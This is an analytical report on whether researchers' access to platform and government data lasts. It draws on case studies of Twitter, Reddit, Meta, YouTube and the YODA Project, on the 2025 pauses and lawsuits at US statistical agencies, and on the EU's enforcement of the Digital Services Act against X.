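When a company opens a program, it expects a better reputation, findings it can use and perhaps less pressure from regulators. In return it pays staff, accepts some legal risk, puts up with embarrassing results and gives away data it might have sold. It opens the program because the benefits seem to outweigh these drawbacks. Researchers then spend months writing software, training students and winning grants for work that depends on this access.

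Some years later, the company compares the program's benefits and drawbacks again. Researchers' investment in the program barely affects this comparison, because the company doesn't bear their loss. If the drawbacks now outweigh the benefits, the company is better off closing the program, whatever it said at the launch. Twitter's 2021 promise of continued support for academics, for example, lasted only two years.

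In a simple model, a company keeps a research access program as long as the program's yearly value plus the penalty for ending it is greater than its yearly cost. Suppose a program brings in goodwill and findings worth $3 million a year and costs $2 million. A buyer then offers $2 million a year for the data, on condition that the company stops giving it away. Keeping the program now costs $4 million, counting the lost sale, so the company will close it unless the penalty is more than $1 million. In a voluntary program, the penalty is mostly bad publicity. A contract can add damages, and a law can add fines.

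The company can also lose when researchers expect a program to close. They will put less work into it, which leaves the company with fewer useful findings and less reason to continue.

### What shifts the balance

Privacy became a much larger concern for companies in 2018, when news broke that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. An academic had collected the data through a quiz app, so research access began to look like a liability. Bastos describes a "data lockdown" of social media platforms after the scandal and writes that Meta set the trend by drastically restricting access to Facebook and Instagram data that year. The restrictions also affected researchers who had never misused data.

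Reddit restricted access after its data became more valuable. In April 2023 the company said it would start charging for data used to train AI models. Its chief executive, Steve Huffman, told the *New York Times* that researchers would still get free access, as Fortune (2023) reported. Soon afterwards Reddit cut off Pushshift, an independent archive of Reddit posts. Thousands of academics used the archive, according to *Restricting Reddit Data Access Threatens Online Safety & Public-Interest Research*, an open letter from the Coalition for Independent Technology Research. Huffman may have meant only that Reddit's own API would stay free, which did little for researchers whose studies relied on Pushshift.

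Reddit probably cut off Pushshift for privacy reasons as well as money. Platformer's *Reddit goes dark* reports that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it a reason to look for new revenue. Pushshift also kept posts that users had deleted and was slow to remove them on request, which Reagle's *On TheoryOfReddit* calls one of the "purported reasons" for the cutoff. This privacy concern was real, though acting on it also helped a company that wanted to sell its data.

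In June 2023, thousands of Reddit forums closed in protest at the prices Reddit had set for outside apps. Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, told the Associated Press that the protest would change nothing because "we made a business decision that we're not negotiating on" (Fortune, 2023). According to a copy of a Reddit statement posted by Lvxferre, a user of the forum network Lemmy, the company said it was working with Pushshift to restore access for verified forum moderators. That would still leave out most researchers, who are not moderators.

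Reddit later promised its own research program. *Ethical Approaches to Working with Reddit Data*, a blog post by Axel Bruns (writing as Snurb, 2025), reports that a speaker at an October 2025 conference said the program had failed to materialize. *Reddit for Researchers Beta Program is Growing*, by Reddit's partner OpenMined, describes a growing test with approved academics. Both may be right, since a test with selected participants is not yet a program that most researchers can use.

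A program can also lose its supporters inside the company. Del Harvey, then Twitter's head of trust and safety, oversaw the work that grew into the Twitter Moderation Research Consortium, which gave academics a database of accounts that Twitter had removed, mainly for taking part in state-backed influence campaigns. The final release covered 115,474 accounts and more than a terabyte of images and videos, according to Bastos. Twitter ended access after Elon Musk bought the company. Musk was also cutting staff and costs, so it's hard to say how much the loss of a supporter mattered by itself. CrowdTangle stayed open for three years after losing its defenders at Facebook in 2021.

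Regulation can encourage companies to start voluntary access or to end it. A company that expects a legal duty has a reason to build a program early. In a submission to Arcom, the French media regulator, Google (2023) cited the launch of the YouTube Researcher Program as a recent example of its work with academics, then welcomed the coming EU rules on data access. Once the duty applies, a company can drop any access the law doesn't require, as Meta may have done with CrowdTangle.

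### Access on the company's terms

A company that can refuse individual requests may never need to close its program. Two of Facebook's collaborations with academics show how much a company can control while access continues.

Social Science One was an academic body set up to help outside researchers study Facebook's effect on elections and democracy. Eight philanthropic organizations paid for the research, the Social Science Research Council, a US nonprofit, organized the review of proposals from July 2018, and Facebook was to supply the data. *Statement from Social Science Research Council President Alondra Nelson* (Nelson, 2019) reports that more than a year later, 83 selected scholars had only part of the data they had been led to expect, and some could not do their approved research as a result. The funders blamed technical and legal complexities that all sides had underestimated, and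 gave Facebook until September 30, 2019, to deliver the data.

Facebook released another dataset that September, but the funders decided not to extend their support, and the original project wound down by the end of the year, according to the Hewlett Foundation (2019). The Council paid all current researchers' grants in full, but the researchers lost time and data. Social Science One and Facebook said in a joint statement that access would continue.

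Facebook did release the dataset, which counted views, clicks, shares and reactions for every web address that users had shared publicly at least 100 times since January 2017. In September 2021, it announced that it had accidentally left out US users with no detectable political leanings, about half of its users in the country, according to the addendum to *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*. Data from other countries was not affected. Dozens of papers had relied on the dataset since February 2020, Gary King, the Harvard professor who co-chaired Social Science One, said in a news report carried in Slashdot's *Facebook Admits It Sent Misinformation Researchers Flawed Data*.

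ETCentric's *Facebook Apologizes for Providing Researchers Flawed Data* reports that Fabio Giglietto, a social media researcher at the University of Urbino, found the error by comparing the dataset with figures on top posts that Facebook had published in August 2021. He could spot it only because Facebook had released this second set of figures. Researchers had been using the data for 19 months. Facebook called the problem a technical error.

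For the 2020 US presidential election, Facebook gave another group of academics much deeper access. Professors Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker picked 15 colleagues, and together they worked with Meta's researchers. In some experiments, users deactivated their accounts or saw posts in chronological order instead of the algorithm's order. The outside academics took no money from the company and had "full operational and intellectual independence", according to Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023).

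Michael Wagner, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, was the project's independent observer. He attended more than 500 hours of meetings and conducted 41 interviews. In *Science* in 2023, he judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy but described the academics' freedom as "independence by permission". He did not think the project should be a model for later ones.

Hendrix (2023), in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, asked Wagner what he meant. The academics controlled the design of the studies, the interpretation and the framing of the papers, but Meta set limits on what they could do:

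- Meta paid for the study and could refuse requests on privacy or legal grounds.
- It did not let the academics invent new features to test.
- It kept the raw data on individual users. The academics checked code and watched Meta's researchers run analyses on a shared screen.
- It guided the order of the papers. Its researchers recommended starting with the experiments, which they expected to show the smallest effects.

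Wagner does not treat the order of the papers as proof of manipulation, because the experiments were also the quickest to analyze. Meta refused to give one team data on who followed whom, but after *Science* had accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher remarked that the team could have used network data after all. Wagner accepts that this may have been a misunderstanding, but former employees had told him that Meta's researchers would answer precise questions truthfully without volunteering what else was possible.

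The academics had some influence. When Meta wanted to publish a statement by Nick Clegg before the papers came out, Stroud and Tucker objected and Meta waited. But they could not know everything Meta was doing to its platform. It later emerged that Facebook had significantly changed its algorithm during the study, which may have reduced polarizing content (Heiss and Freiling, 2026, *Addressing social media platforms' influence on academic research*). The researchers acknowledged that this could have affected their results. Other teams had few ways to check, because Meta had given access only to its partners.

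### The odds over a whole project

Even a modest yearly risk of closure adds up over a long project. If a program has the same chance h of closing every year, it survives one year with probability 1 − h, two years with probability (1 − h) × (1 − h), and n years with probability (1 − h)^n.

| Yearly risk of closure | Access lasts one year | Three years | Five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 86% | 77% |
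| 20% | 80% | 51% | 33% |
| 40% | 60% | 22% | 8% |

If the yearly risk of losing access is 20%, a three-year project has about an even chance of keeping its access to the end. For that chance to be 90%, the yearly risk would have to be below about 3.5%.

A project that relies on more than one program is more likely to lose access it needs. If a team needs two platforms for three years, and each has an independent 20% chance of ending access each year, the team has a 26% chance of keeping both. The chance is higher if the same events tend to close both programs, because the closures then overlap more often.

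In practice, the risk that a program ends rises when the company changes hands or stops admitting users, and it differs between programs. Suppose half of all programs have a yearly risk of 5% and the other half 40%. After five years, 77% of the safer programs and 8% of the riskier ones remain, so about 91% of the survivors are from the safer half. A researcher who can't tell the two kinds apart therefore has better odds of lasting access with an older program.

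However, a program's age is a poor guide to how much longer it will last when the company changes owners. Twitter's API was 16 years old when the company, under a new owner, announced the end of free access. The formula also covers only outright closure, not gradual narrowing of access.

### Programs that have lasted

Google described the YouTube Researcher Program as recently launched in June 2023, and the program was still open in December 2026. It gives students, research staff and faculty at accredited nonprofit institutions a larger allowance on YouTube's ordinary API, which returns data about public videos. According to YouTube's *How it works*, the program does not restrict research topics. The page lists 60 countries and territories, but it is not clear whether that list has grown since the launch.

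The underlying API does well in independent tests. For *Data Not Found* (2026), NetLab at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro and a team at the University of Cambridge rated 15 platforms on the data they offered in Brazil, the EU and the UK. YouTube scored 88 out of 100 for user-generated content in all three places. The API's terms also say that YouTube will try to keep existing functions working for six months after it announces a change that would break users' software.

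Researchers still face limits. NetLab UFRJ calculated that a project without a larger allowance can retrieve at most 5,000 videos a day through search. The same search can return different videos when repeated, and researchers must refresh or delete stored data every 30 days. The score covers public posts and videos, but not how the recommendation algorithm works. Heiss and Freiling describe YouTube as having been even more restrictive than Meta in giving access to its internal workings.

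The Yale University Open Data Access (YODA) Project has lasted longer and has grown. Since October 2014 it has handled outside requests for anonymized patient data from Johnson & Johnson's clinical trials. According to HealthWorks Collective, Johnson & Johnson was the first company to let an independent third party make all decisions about releasing its data.

Researchers send a proposal to the YODA team, which reviews it without knowing who they are. Johnson & Johnson can't block a request and has no say in what researchers publish, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Data Sharing for Research* (2023). Approved researchers analyze the data on a secure platform, where they may add their own data. They can take away their results but not the patient records. The companies that share data pay the project's costs.

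By March 2017, the YODA project had received about 60 requests, and Johnson & Johnson had prepared more than 180 trials for sharing (Clinical Research News, *Johnson & Johnson Invests More Data In YODA Project*, 2017). By November 2024, the project had approved 433 proposals, which had led to 154 publications (Johnson & Johnson, *Ten years of YODA*). Clinical Leader (2025) gives slightly different totals of 431 proposals and 157 publications for January 1, 2025. In January 2026, YODA listed more than 500 trials from all its data partners, according to Yale School of Public Health's *Yale University Open Data Access (YODA)*.

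YODA solves only part of the commitment problem. Johnson & Johnson can't turn down a critic whose proposal the reviewers have approved, but YODA lists only trials that their sponsors have agreed to share. The company could therefore let the project shrink by adding no new trials or withdrawing its funding. The company's data also becomes available only 18 months after a study ends.

The two programs share features that would help them last. Neither seems to cost its company many sales. YouTube gives away API credentials anyway, and a finished drug trial has probably already served its main commercial purpose. Both programs also limit what researchers may keep, which reduces the company's legal risk but makes some research harder.

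Outside pressure also helps access last. Johnson & Johnson joined YODA partly to comply with data-sharing principles that two drug industry associations had issued in 2013, after public calls for more transparency. Leaving would mean breaking with an industry standard. EU law requires YouTube to provide some data, but that can't fully explain why its program also accepts researchers in Kenya and Vietnam. Google limits a broader program, covering Maps, Play, Search, Shopping and YouTube, to researchers at EU institutions, according to Google's *Learn About the Researcher Program*.

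It seems a program can last without independent review, since YouTube's has lasted even though the company itself decides whom to admit. But YODA's independence does protect against the kind of selective refusal that Wagner saw at Meta.

Bastos explains that the designers of the social network Bluesky assumed all content except private messages would be open, so anyone can receive the full live stream of posts, and users can host their own content on separate servers. The company therefore has less control over access, and it also has no advertising business to protect. But storing the raw stream takes several terabytes a day, and Bluesky is too new to show how long such openness lasts.

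### Why famous closures give no failure rate

CrowdTangle, Twitter's academic track and Pushshift are well known because they closed and many researchers depended on them. Programs that keep running get much less attention, so a list of memorable cases makes closure look more common than it is. Small programs can also end without anyone reporting it, which can make closure look less common than it is. YouTube and YODA aren't representative either, because they are examples of programs that lasted.

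To calculate a yearly failure rate, someone would have to divide the number of closures by the total years that all programs, including the obscure ones, had been open. Ten closures in 50 program-years would mean a yearly risk of 20%, and a three-year project would have a 51% chance of keeping its access throughout. The same ten closures in 1,000 program-years would mean a yearly risk of 1%, which raises that chance to 97%.

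No such count appears to exist. The closest is *Data Not Found*, which scores the same 15 platforms by the same criteria across regions. Only YouTube and Bluesky reached the top band for user-generated content, even in Brazil, which has no law requiring this access. NetLab UFRJ reports that ten platforms scored 60 points or fewer in every region, and that six of those offered no access. Facebook and Instagram scored very low because the criteria heavily penalize secure environments like the Meta Content Library's.

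The index describes access at a single point in time, so it can't show how many programs had opened and closed before then. A platform that scored zero may have closed a program or never had one.

Other evidence suggests that access has become harder to get. In a 2025 survey by the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, more than 60% of researchers reported barriers to essential data, according to NetLab UFRJ's *Transparency and Information Integrity*. A British expert taskforce also concluded that platforms had restricted or withdrawn research tools in recent years (Gardener, 2026, *Final report*). These findings don't show how often programs fail, because researchers can face barriers without any program closing, and one large closure can affect thousands of them.

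A full count of closures would require a definition of closure. A count of only the programs that shut down completely would miss Twitter's API, which still exists but charges for access, and Social Science One, which lost its funders but kept providing data.

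## Does census law guarantee researchers access, and did it hold in 2025?

Census law does not guarantee researchers access. It only permits the Census Bureau to admit outside researchers, and a 2018 law entitles applicants to a decision but not to data. The Bureau's program kept running in 2025. Four other federal agencies stopped reviewing applications, postponed them or withdrew data, mainly for lack of staff. After researchers sued, the Department of Education kept a remote-access service that it had planned to close, but by September 2026 it had gone about 18 months without processing an application from a new user.

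### What the census law allows

Section 23(c) of Title 13 lets the Census Bureau use outsiders as temporary staff, but only to help with the Bureau's own work. A researcher who wants confidential wage records therefore has to show how the project would benefit the Bureau, for example by finding errors in a survey or producing better population estimates.

Researchers whose projects the Bureau approves swear an oath to observe section 9 of the same law. Section 9 forbids them to use the records for anything but statistics, to publish anything that would identify a person or business, or to show individual records to anyone who has not taken the oath. Researchers who break the oath face up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000, and they remain bound by it after the project ends.

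These rules protect the people and businesses that answered the Bureau's questions, but they don't require the Bureau to keep a research site open or let an approved project finish.

Even so, the program the Bureau built on this permission has lasted more than 30 years. The Bureau opened its first research data center in Boston in 1994, so that researchers no longer had to work at its headquarters near Washington. Universities and other research institutions joined as hosts, and the network has grown to 37 sites. Other agencies began to offer their confidential data there, and the sites became known as Federal Statistical Research Data Centers.

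The Bureau has good reasons to keep the centers open even without a legal duty. Every approved project must be of some use to it, and the host institutions share the cost. The records stay on the Bureau's computers, and staff check results before researchers take them away. The YODA project, which shares drug trial data, has lasted under similar conditions.

### What the 2018 law added

Before December 2022, researchers had to follow a separate procedure for each federal agency whose confidential data they needed. The Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018, or Evidence Act, required a single procedure, the Standard Application Process, for 16 statistical agencies and units. The Act added Section 3583 of Title 44, which includes rules on deadlines and appeals.

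The White House budget office set the length of the deadlines in a 2022 memorandum, as the statute does not specify it. An agency has 12 weeks to review an application for its own data, and applications that involve several agencies may take 24 weeks. No limit applies if somebody outside the process, such as a state government, also has to approve. The budget office could lengthen these periods without asking Congress.

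The deadlines also don't cover the period after an agency approves a project, when the researcher may still need a security check and a signed agreement before seeing any data. Applicants can appeal only a rejection, so they cannot appeal if the agency never reviews their application.

Enforcement is mild. When an agency doesn't comply, the memorandum requires the budget office to work with it until it does, according to the *Standard Application Process Annual Report for 2025* (2026) from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), which manages the process for the other agencies. Three years after the launch, the process's governing board was still trying to get the Energy Information Administration and the Social Security Administration's research office to list their available data in the common catalog.

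### Four agencies cut back

NCSES reports that researchers submitted 317 applications in 2025, out of 1,191 since the process began. The other 874 came in the first two years, about 437 a year, so the 2025 total was about 27% lower. The pauses account for part of the drop, because some agencies stopped taking applications.

On average, agencies met the deadlines, taking 53 days to review an application for one agency's data, against a limit of 84, and 129 days for several agencies' data, against a limit of 168. But NCSES acknowledges that some applications at the paused agencies exceeded the limit. If the averages cover only finished reviews, applications still waiting would not raise them.

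| Agency | What it did in 2025 | Reason it gave | What happened to approved projects | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Center for Education Statistics | Paused applications and reviews in March | Too few staff | Some support continued, including checks of results | In August 2026, decided to resume, with no date |
| Statistics of Income Division, Internal Revenue Service (IRS) | Asked in May to postpone its June application window | Freeze on personnel work | Projects approved in 2024 stayed on hold | In January 2026, still looking for ways to resume |
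| Center for Behavioral Health Statistics and Quality | Paused new applications for its drug use survey in June | Too few staff | Checks of results continued | Planned to resume in mid-January 2026 |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics | Suspended all but six datasets in July | Limited resources | Canceled, except those using one dataset on fatal work injuries | In January 2026, still looking for ways to reopen |

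The Bureau of Labor Statistics went furthest, canceling both pending and ongoing projects that used the suspended datasets, so researchers lost access it had already approved. It allowed projects using one dataset on fatal work injuries to continue through June 2026. The six datasets that stayed open come from surveys that follow groups of young Americans over many years. About 80% of applications to the agency are for these datasets, so the suspension would not have affected most future applicants. The Evidence Act was of little help to researchers whose ongoing projects were canceled, because section 3583 regulates how agencies handle applications, not how long they must support a project.

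The IRS's Statistics of Income Division had approved projects from its 2024 round but could not bring the researchers in. Outside researchers need a personnel agreement before they can work with the division's tax data, and the freeze kept the division from starting any. The division told NCSES that accepting more applications would only lengthen the queue.

The Center for Behavioral Health Statistics and Quality made the smallest cut. It finished reviewing the applications it already had and kept checking approved researchers' results.

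NCSES reports no pause at the other 12 agencies, which include the Census Bureau, the Bureau of Economic Analysis and the National Center for Health Statistics. Five of those 12 had never received an application through the common portal, so the count overstates how well the process held up. Of the 11 agencies that had received applications, four cut back in 2025.

The paused agencies still had duties to applicants. Under interim guidance from the budget office, a notice about the pauses went up on the portal, and the process's managers emailed researchers with draft, pending or approved applications. The agencies and managers also had to update the budget office at least every eight weeks. As a result, researchers could find out which agencies had paused and why. But the guidance set no date for ending a pause. The budget office is also part of the administration that was cutting agencies'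 staff.

The Evidence Act calls for outreach to researchers and other users, but this lapsed across the whole process in January 2025, when the National Science Foundation, which houses NCSES, paused its public communications. The pause stopped the newsletter, public webinars and listening sessions, and was still in force a year later.

### How education researchers lost access

The National Center for Education Statistics has a stronger legal duty to researchers than the Census Bureau does. The center is part of the Institute of Education Sciences, a research agency in the Department of Education. Under the Education Sciences Reform Act of 2002, data the institute collects "shall be made available to the public", subject to confidentiality rules. The center must also give interested parties "direct access" to its data for research, on terms the center may set.

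Researchers need a license to use records that could identify a student or teacher. Some license holders receive the data on discs, which they may use only on an offline computer in a secure room. Others log in to a secure website from their own computers.

On February 10, 2025, the institute announced by email that it was ending remote access. The same day, it began canceling the contracts through which it did most of its work. The Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, had urged the cancellations. Judge Trevor McFadden of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia gives this account in his *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), drawing on the researchers' filings.

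A month later, on March 11, the department announced layoffs that removed about 90% of the institute's staff and, according to the researchers who sued, 97% of the statistics center's. Before the layoffs, the center had fewer than 100 employees, who relied on more than 1,000 contractors. A March 14 Hechinger Report headline described a "skeletal staff of 3" at the center. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *National Academy of Education v. Department of Education* lists the article among the exhibits in one of the lawsuits.

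That same day, the American Educational Research Association warned that the center might cancel access to restricted-use data as early as March 20. AERA (2025) asked researchers to contact their members of Congress and describe the work they would lose.

The center also stopped handling applications for new licenses, but it is unclear exactly when it decided to. A department official dated the pause to shortly after February 10, while the institute's acting director said the decision came with the March layoffs. Pulver, Early and Rosenbaum (2026) cite both statements in *Combined Reply Memorandum in Further Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*. They are lawyers at Public Citizen Litigation Group, which represents some of the researchers, so they are arguing one side.

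### The first rulings

Researchers' organizations filed three lawsuits in April 2025. The Association for Education Finance and Policy and the Institute for Higher Education Policy (IHEP) filed one in Washington, and the National Academy of Education and the National Council on Measurement in Education filed another there. Both Washington cases went to McFadden. AERA and the Society for Research on Educational Effectiveness filed the third in Maryland.

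All three suits relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets people harmed by an unlawful agency decision ask a court to cancel it. The decision must be final and specific. In *Lujan v. National Wildlife Federation* (1990), the Supreme Court held that courts can't use the Act to correct a whole government program at once.

On June 3 McFadden denied both Washington groups a preliminary injunction, which would have restored the institute's work while the cases continued. He found that they had combined contract cancellations, layoffs and changes to data access into one complaint about the "dismantling" of the institute. Granting their request would have required him to supervise the agency's daily work.

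But he treated remote access differently from the rest. The first group, he wrote, was challenging one identifiable decision to end one program, and had specifically asked him to reverse it. That claim "might be viable if brought as a standalone APA challenge". He repeated later in the opinion that researchers might be able to contest the end of remote access separately. The second group had weakened its position by leaving the remote-access program out of its proposed order.

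The Maryland researchers lost on June 12, although the judge accepted much of their account. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), Judge Stephanie Gallagher wrote that the layoffs had left the institute with too few people to do what the law required. However, the researchers wanted everyone reinstated and could not show which employees had done the required work. She also refused to order the department to revive contracts that the researchers were not party to. The government had told her it would maintain access to existing data, which she considered the more pressing concern.

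A court in Massachusetts had gone further in May and ordered the department to reinstate the employees it had laid off, including those at the institute. The Supreme Court paused that order in July.

### Did the lawsuit save remote access?

The first Washington group followed McFadden's hint and filed a new complaint on June 18 against eight separate decisions, including the end of remote access and the halt on new license applications. On June 30 the institute told researchers that remote access would continue. The group dropped its claim about remote access on July 16, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Association for Education Finance and Policy v. McMahon*.

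IHEP's *Big Win* (2025), a press release from one of the plaintiffs, presents the reversal as a victory for the lawsuit. The timing supports this, since the announcement came 27 days after McFadden said the claim might succeed and 12 days after the group rewrote it in the form he suggested. The department also reinstated a canceled study of how students pay for college, another of the eight decisions. The department had good reason to concede its weakest points before McFadden could rule on them.

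The rewritten claim can't have been the only cause. By June 12, before the new complaint, the government had already promised the Maryland judge that it would maintain access to existing data. It made that promise in a lawsuit, but no court had ordered the department to do anything. AERA had also been urging researchers since March to lobby Congress, which is another possible explanation.

Cost may also have mattered. The department could keep remote access going by paying a contractor. *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (Early, Rosenbaum and Pulver, 2026) describes a contract dated July 1, 2025, the day after the announcement, that covered data hosting and remote access for 262 users. Reviewing new applications would have required staff whom the department had just laid off. The department did not restart those reviews, even though the same lawsuit also challenged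 its decision to stop them.

The lawsuits probably helped, then, but they don't seem to have been enough by themselves. They worked where the department could comply cheaply.

The reversal also gave researchers less than they had before. It covered only existing users, and some of them could not publish their findings. Researchers who use restricted data must submit their results for a confidentiality check before publication, and Public Citizen complained in a press release of delays lasting months. Public Citizen's *Association for Education Finance and Policy v. McMahon*, a case summary by the plaintiffs' lawyers, mentions three IHEP requests to publish that the department had failed to process. But NCSES reports that the center kept checking results in 2025, so the checks had apparently slowed rather than stopped.

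### The dispute over new applications

The halt on new licenses became the main dispute over data access. In February 2026 McFadden rejected the department's requests to dismiss the two Washington cases. Bloomberg Government's *Education Department Fails to Escape Suit Over Research Cuts* (2026) reports that he found the organizations had adequately claimed they lost information the law entitled them to.

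McFadden's ruling made it harder for an agency to avoid a lawsuit by calling a closure temporary. The department had argued that a pause was not a final decision, so nobody could challenge it yet. In a passage quoted by Pulver and colleagues, McFadden wrote that a decision to pause "is itself final" when nothing suggests that the agency left it open to further consideration. He also held that the case was about statutory duties, which the department could meet with new contractors, grants or its own employees. A case about contracts would have gone to a different court.

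The two sides then asked him to decide the case without a trial. The researchers argue that the center may set terms for access but may not refuse it altogether. The department answers that the law sets no deadline for licenses and doesn't entitle any applicant to a license. It also says it hasn't denied any applications, since the pending ones remain in the queue.

Kirsten Slungaard Mumma, a professor and member of the Association for Education Finance and Policy, has been in that queue since December 2024. By September 2026 she had waited about 21 months, while the budget office allows 12 weeks for one agency's data. The department correctly says it has not rejected her, but this also means she has no rejection to appeal.

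The center has taken some steps toward reopening. In May 2026 it invited bids for a five-year contract requiring a company to decide applications within 30 days. In August the department said it would start accepting applications again but gave no date. A notice on the new government-wide portal, which opened in June 2026, still described applications and reviews as paused "until further notice", according to SAP Portal's *About the Agency*. The notice is undated, so it may be older than the August decision.

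According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse docket, McFadden had ordered a hearing but had not issued a final ruling by mid-November 2026, 19 months after the first lawsuit was filed.

### What the law protected

Access held up better at the Census Bureau, where the law permits it ("may"), than at the education statistics center, where the law requires it ("shall"). This legal difference can't explain the outcome. President Trump had ordered the Secretary of Education to work toward closing the department, while the Census Bureau faced no such order. The legal duty to researchers did not prevent the cuts at an agency whose leaders wanted to shrink it. This compares only two agencies over less than two years, so it doesn't show that mandates are generally useless.

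The law did give education researchers a judge who could examine the decision, which Twitter's users lacked. The department had to defend the pause in public and hand over internal records. Early and colleagues found in those records a department spreadsheet from February 7, 2025, that labeled the contracts for four long-term studies "Statutory, Mandated, or Critical". Three days later, the department canceled all four contracts, citing only the government's convenience.

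But lawsuits are too slow for most research projects. A doctoral student who applied for a license in early 2025 would have had to change topics long before November 2026. Researchers who already had remote access were in a much better position, because the department could keep their accounts running with few staff.

Congress set aside $807 million for the institute in March 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland, but the institute can't answer applications if it doesn't keep the people who review them. Lieberman (2026) reports in *Trump's Education Funding Maneuvers Were Illegal, Judges Rule* that judges ruled against the administration in September 2026 in suits over canceled teacher-training grants and withheld education research money. Such rulings may release funds, but the institute would still have to hire and train new staff.

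Access is of little use if an agency stops collecting the data, and some of the damage is permanent. The Pell Institute's *NCES One Year Later* reports that a lack of prepared data from the center made it harder for the institute to produce the 2026 edition of its report on equity in higher education. One of the four canceled studies had followed students who were in ninth grade in the fall of 2022, and its next round was due in the spring of 2026, when most of them would be in twelfth grade. A court could still order the department to restart the study, but most of those students have now left high school.

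## Has the EU duty to share public platform data been enforced?

The European Commission has enforced the duty against X, but slowly, and most researchers have yet to benefit. It fined X in December 2025, about two years after the duty took effect, and X has until about mid-January 2027 to make the changes it promised. A Berlin court acted faster for one organization, ordering X in February 2026 to give the organization data before an election. The Commission's preliminary findings against Meta and TikTok do not appear to have led to fines.

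### Who has to comply

The Digital Services Act covers online platforms of every size, but its duty to give researchers data applies only to very large platforms and search engines, those that about 10% of the EU population use each month. The European Commission, the EU's executive, decides which services qualify and enforces the Act against them, while national authorities deal with smaller platforms. The list of qualifying services includes some run by Meta, X, Google, TikTok and Zalando, according to the legal summary *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026). In August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT, Roblox and Reddit.

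The Commission can ask a company for information, open formal proceedings and then issue preliminary findings, which the company may answer before any final decision. A company can also settle by offering commitments, which the Commission makes binding. If it doesn't settle, the Commission can issue a final decision fining it up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, and can add daily penalties if it still doesn't comply.

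### What platforms must share, and who decides

Article 40(12) of the Act requires platforms to give researchers access to data that is "publicly accessible" in their online interface, in real time where technically possible. Researchers must be independent of commercial interests, keep the data secure and request only the data their project needs. They may use it only to study systemic risks in the EU, which are broad dangers such as the spread of illegal content, threats to public security or interference with elections.

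The Act does not define "publicly accessible". Verfassungsblog (2025), a legal blog, published an argument that the term should have its ordinary meaning, so researchers should get whatever a platform displays to the public. Platforms have used narrower definitions. Meta has changed its definition three times since launching its research API, according to Bekavac and Palmieri (2026) in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*.

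Bekavac and Palmieri also report gaps in TikTok's research tool. Between 17.7% and 23.3% of the posts that TikTok showed to their test accounts became inaccessible within weeks, and the rate was about twice as high for political posts. The tool returned only 32 of the 186 data fields that a browser received. The missing fields largely record TikTok's own decisions, such as labels from content moderators or signs that it had made a post less visible. Instagram Stories, which disappear after 24 hours, never reach researchers because Meta's tool can take up to four days to add new content.

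Many of the TikTok posts disappeared because they broke the platform's rules. Researchers who study illegal content or election interference need those posts, though a company could reasonably hesitate to keep sharing posts it has removed. A platform could therefore approve every applicant within days and still supply data that omits much of what the Act addresses.

The platform also decides who qualifies for public data, even though the applicants intend to study that platform. It has little reason to be generous, since their findings may embarrass it or help a regulator build a case. The article sets no deadline beyond "without undue delay" and no procedure for challenging a refusal.

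### The case against X

The Commission opened its investigation of X in December 2023 and issued preliminary findings in July 2024. On December 5, 2025, it fined X €120 million in its first non-compliance decision under the Act. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) lists three breaches: a paid blue checkmark that deceived users, an unreliable archive of advertisements, and obstacles to research. The obstacles to research accounted for €40 million of the fine.

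That figure comes from *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* by Marsh and Seiling (2026), who read a partly redacted copy of the decision. Neither is a neutral observer, since Marsh works for AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that had tried and failed to get data from X, and Seiling coordinates a project that follows researchers' applications. Their account is still valuable because it quotes the decision, for which the Commission reviewed X's internal documents and consulted more than 20 researchers and experts.

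For the first five months of the duty, X had no defined process for assessing applications and approved none. In May 2024 it accepted 4.7% of applications. X sometimes took more than a month to reply, while giving applicants two weeks to answer its questions. It would ask for more information on one point and then reject the application on another. Only three employees worked on the requests, all part-time.

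The table sets X's practices beside the Commission's decision and the promises X made in response.

| X's practice | The Commission's decision | X's promise in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected researchers outside the EU and projects not "directly and exclusively" about EU risks | Researchers may live anywhere and need no institution; a study may cover other countries if this helps explain risks in the EU | Revise screening so that it doesn't exclude eligible researchers "in error" |
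| Answered late and asked repeated questions | The review process fell short of Article 40(12) | Process applications much faster, with fewer exchanges |
| Set low limits on data and steered rejected applicants to paid plans | Access must be free, and researchers must be able to request higher limits | Free access with "appropriate volumes of data" |
| Banned scraping, the use of software to copy what a website displays | The ban contradicts Article 40(12) | State in its terms that they do not prohibit eligible researchers from scraping |

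The Commission also examined how long X's grants of access lasted but found no breach. This is a gap for multi-year studies, because X could admit a researcher promptly and free of charge but still end the access before the study is finished.

X had 90 working days, until mid-April 2026, to submit a plan for fixing its advertising archive and researcher access. Its first proposals were inadequate, according to *X's Data Access Remedies Are a Win for Researchers* (Samuel, 2026). The European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, gave its opinion on June 15. It judged the proposed changes partly adequate but the overall plan insufficient, mainly because of weaknesses in how X would have its compliance audited.

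The Commission accepted the plan anyway on July 15, after clarifying several points that X must take into account. X has six months to carry out the plan and must then submit an independent audit (European Commission, *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026). Bekavac and Palmieri worry that the auditor will check only whether X has an application form and revised terms, without comparing the data X supplies with what its users see. They also report that X switched auditors after receiving a report that criticized how it managed systemic risks.

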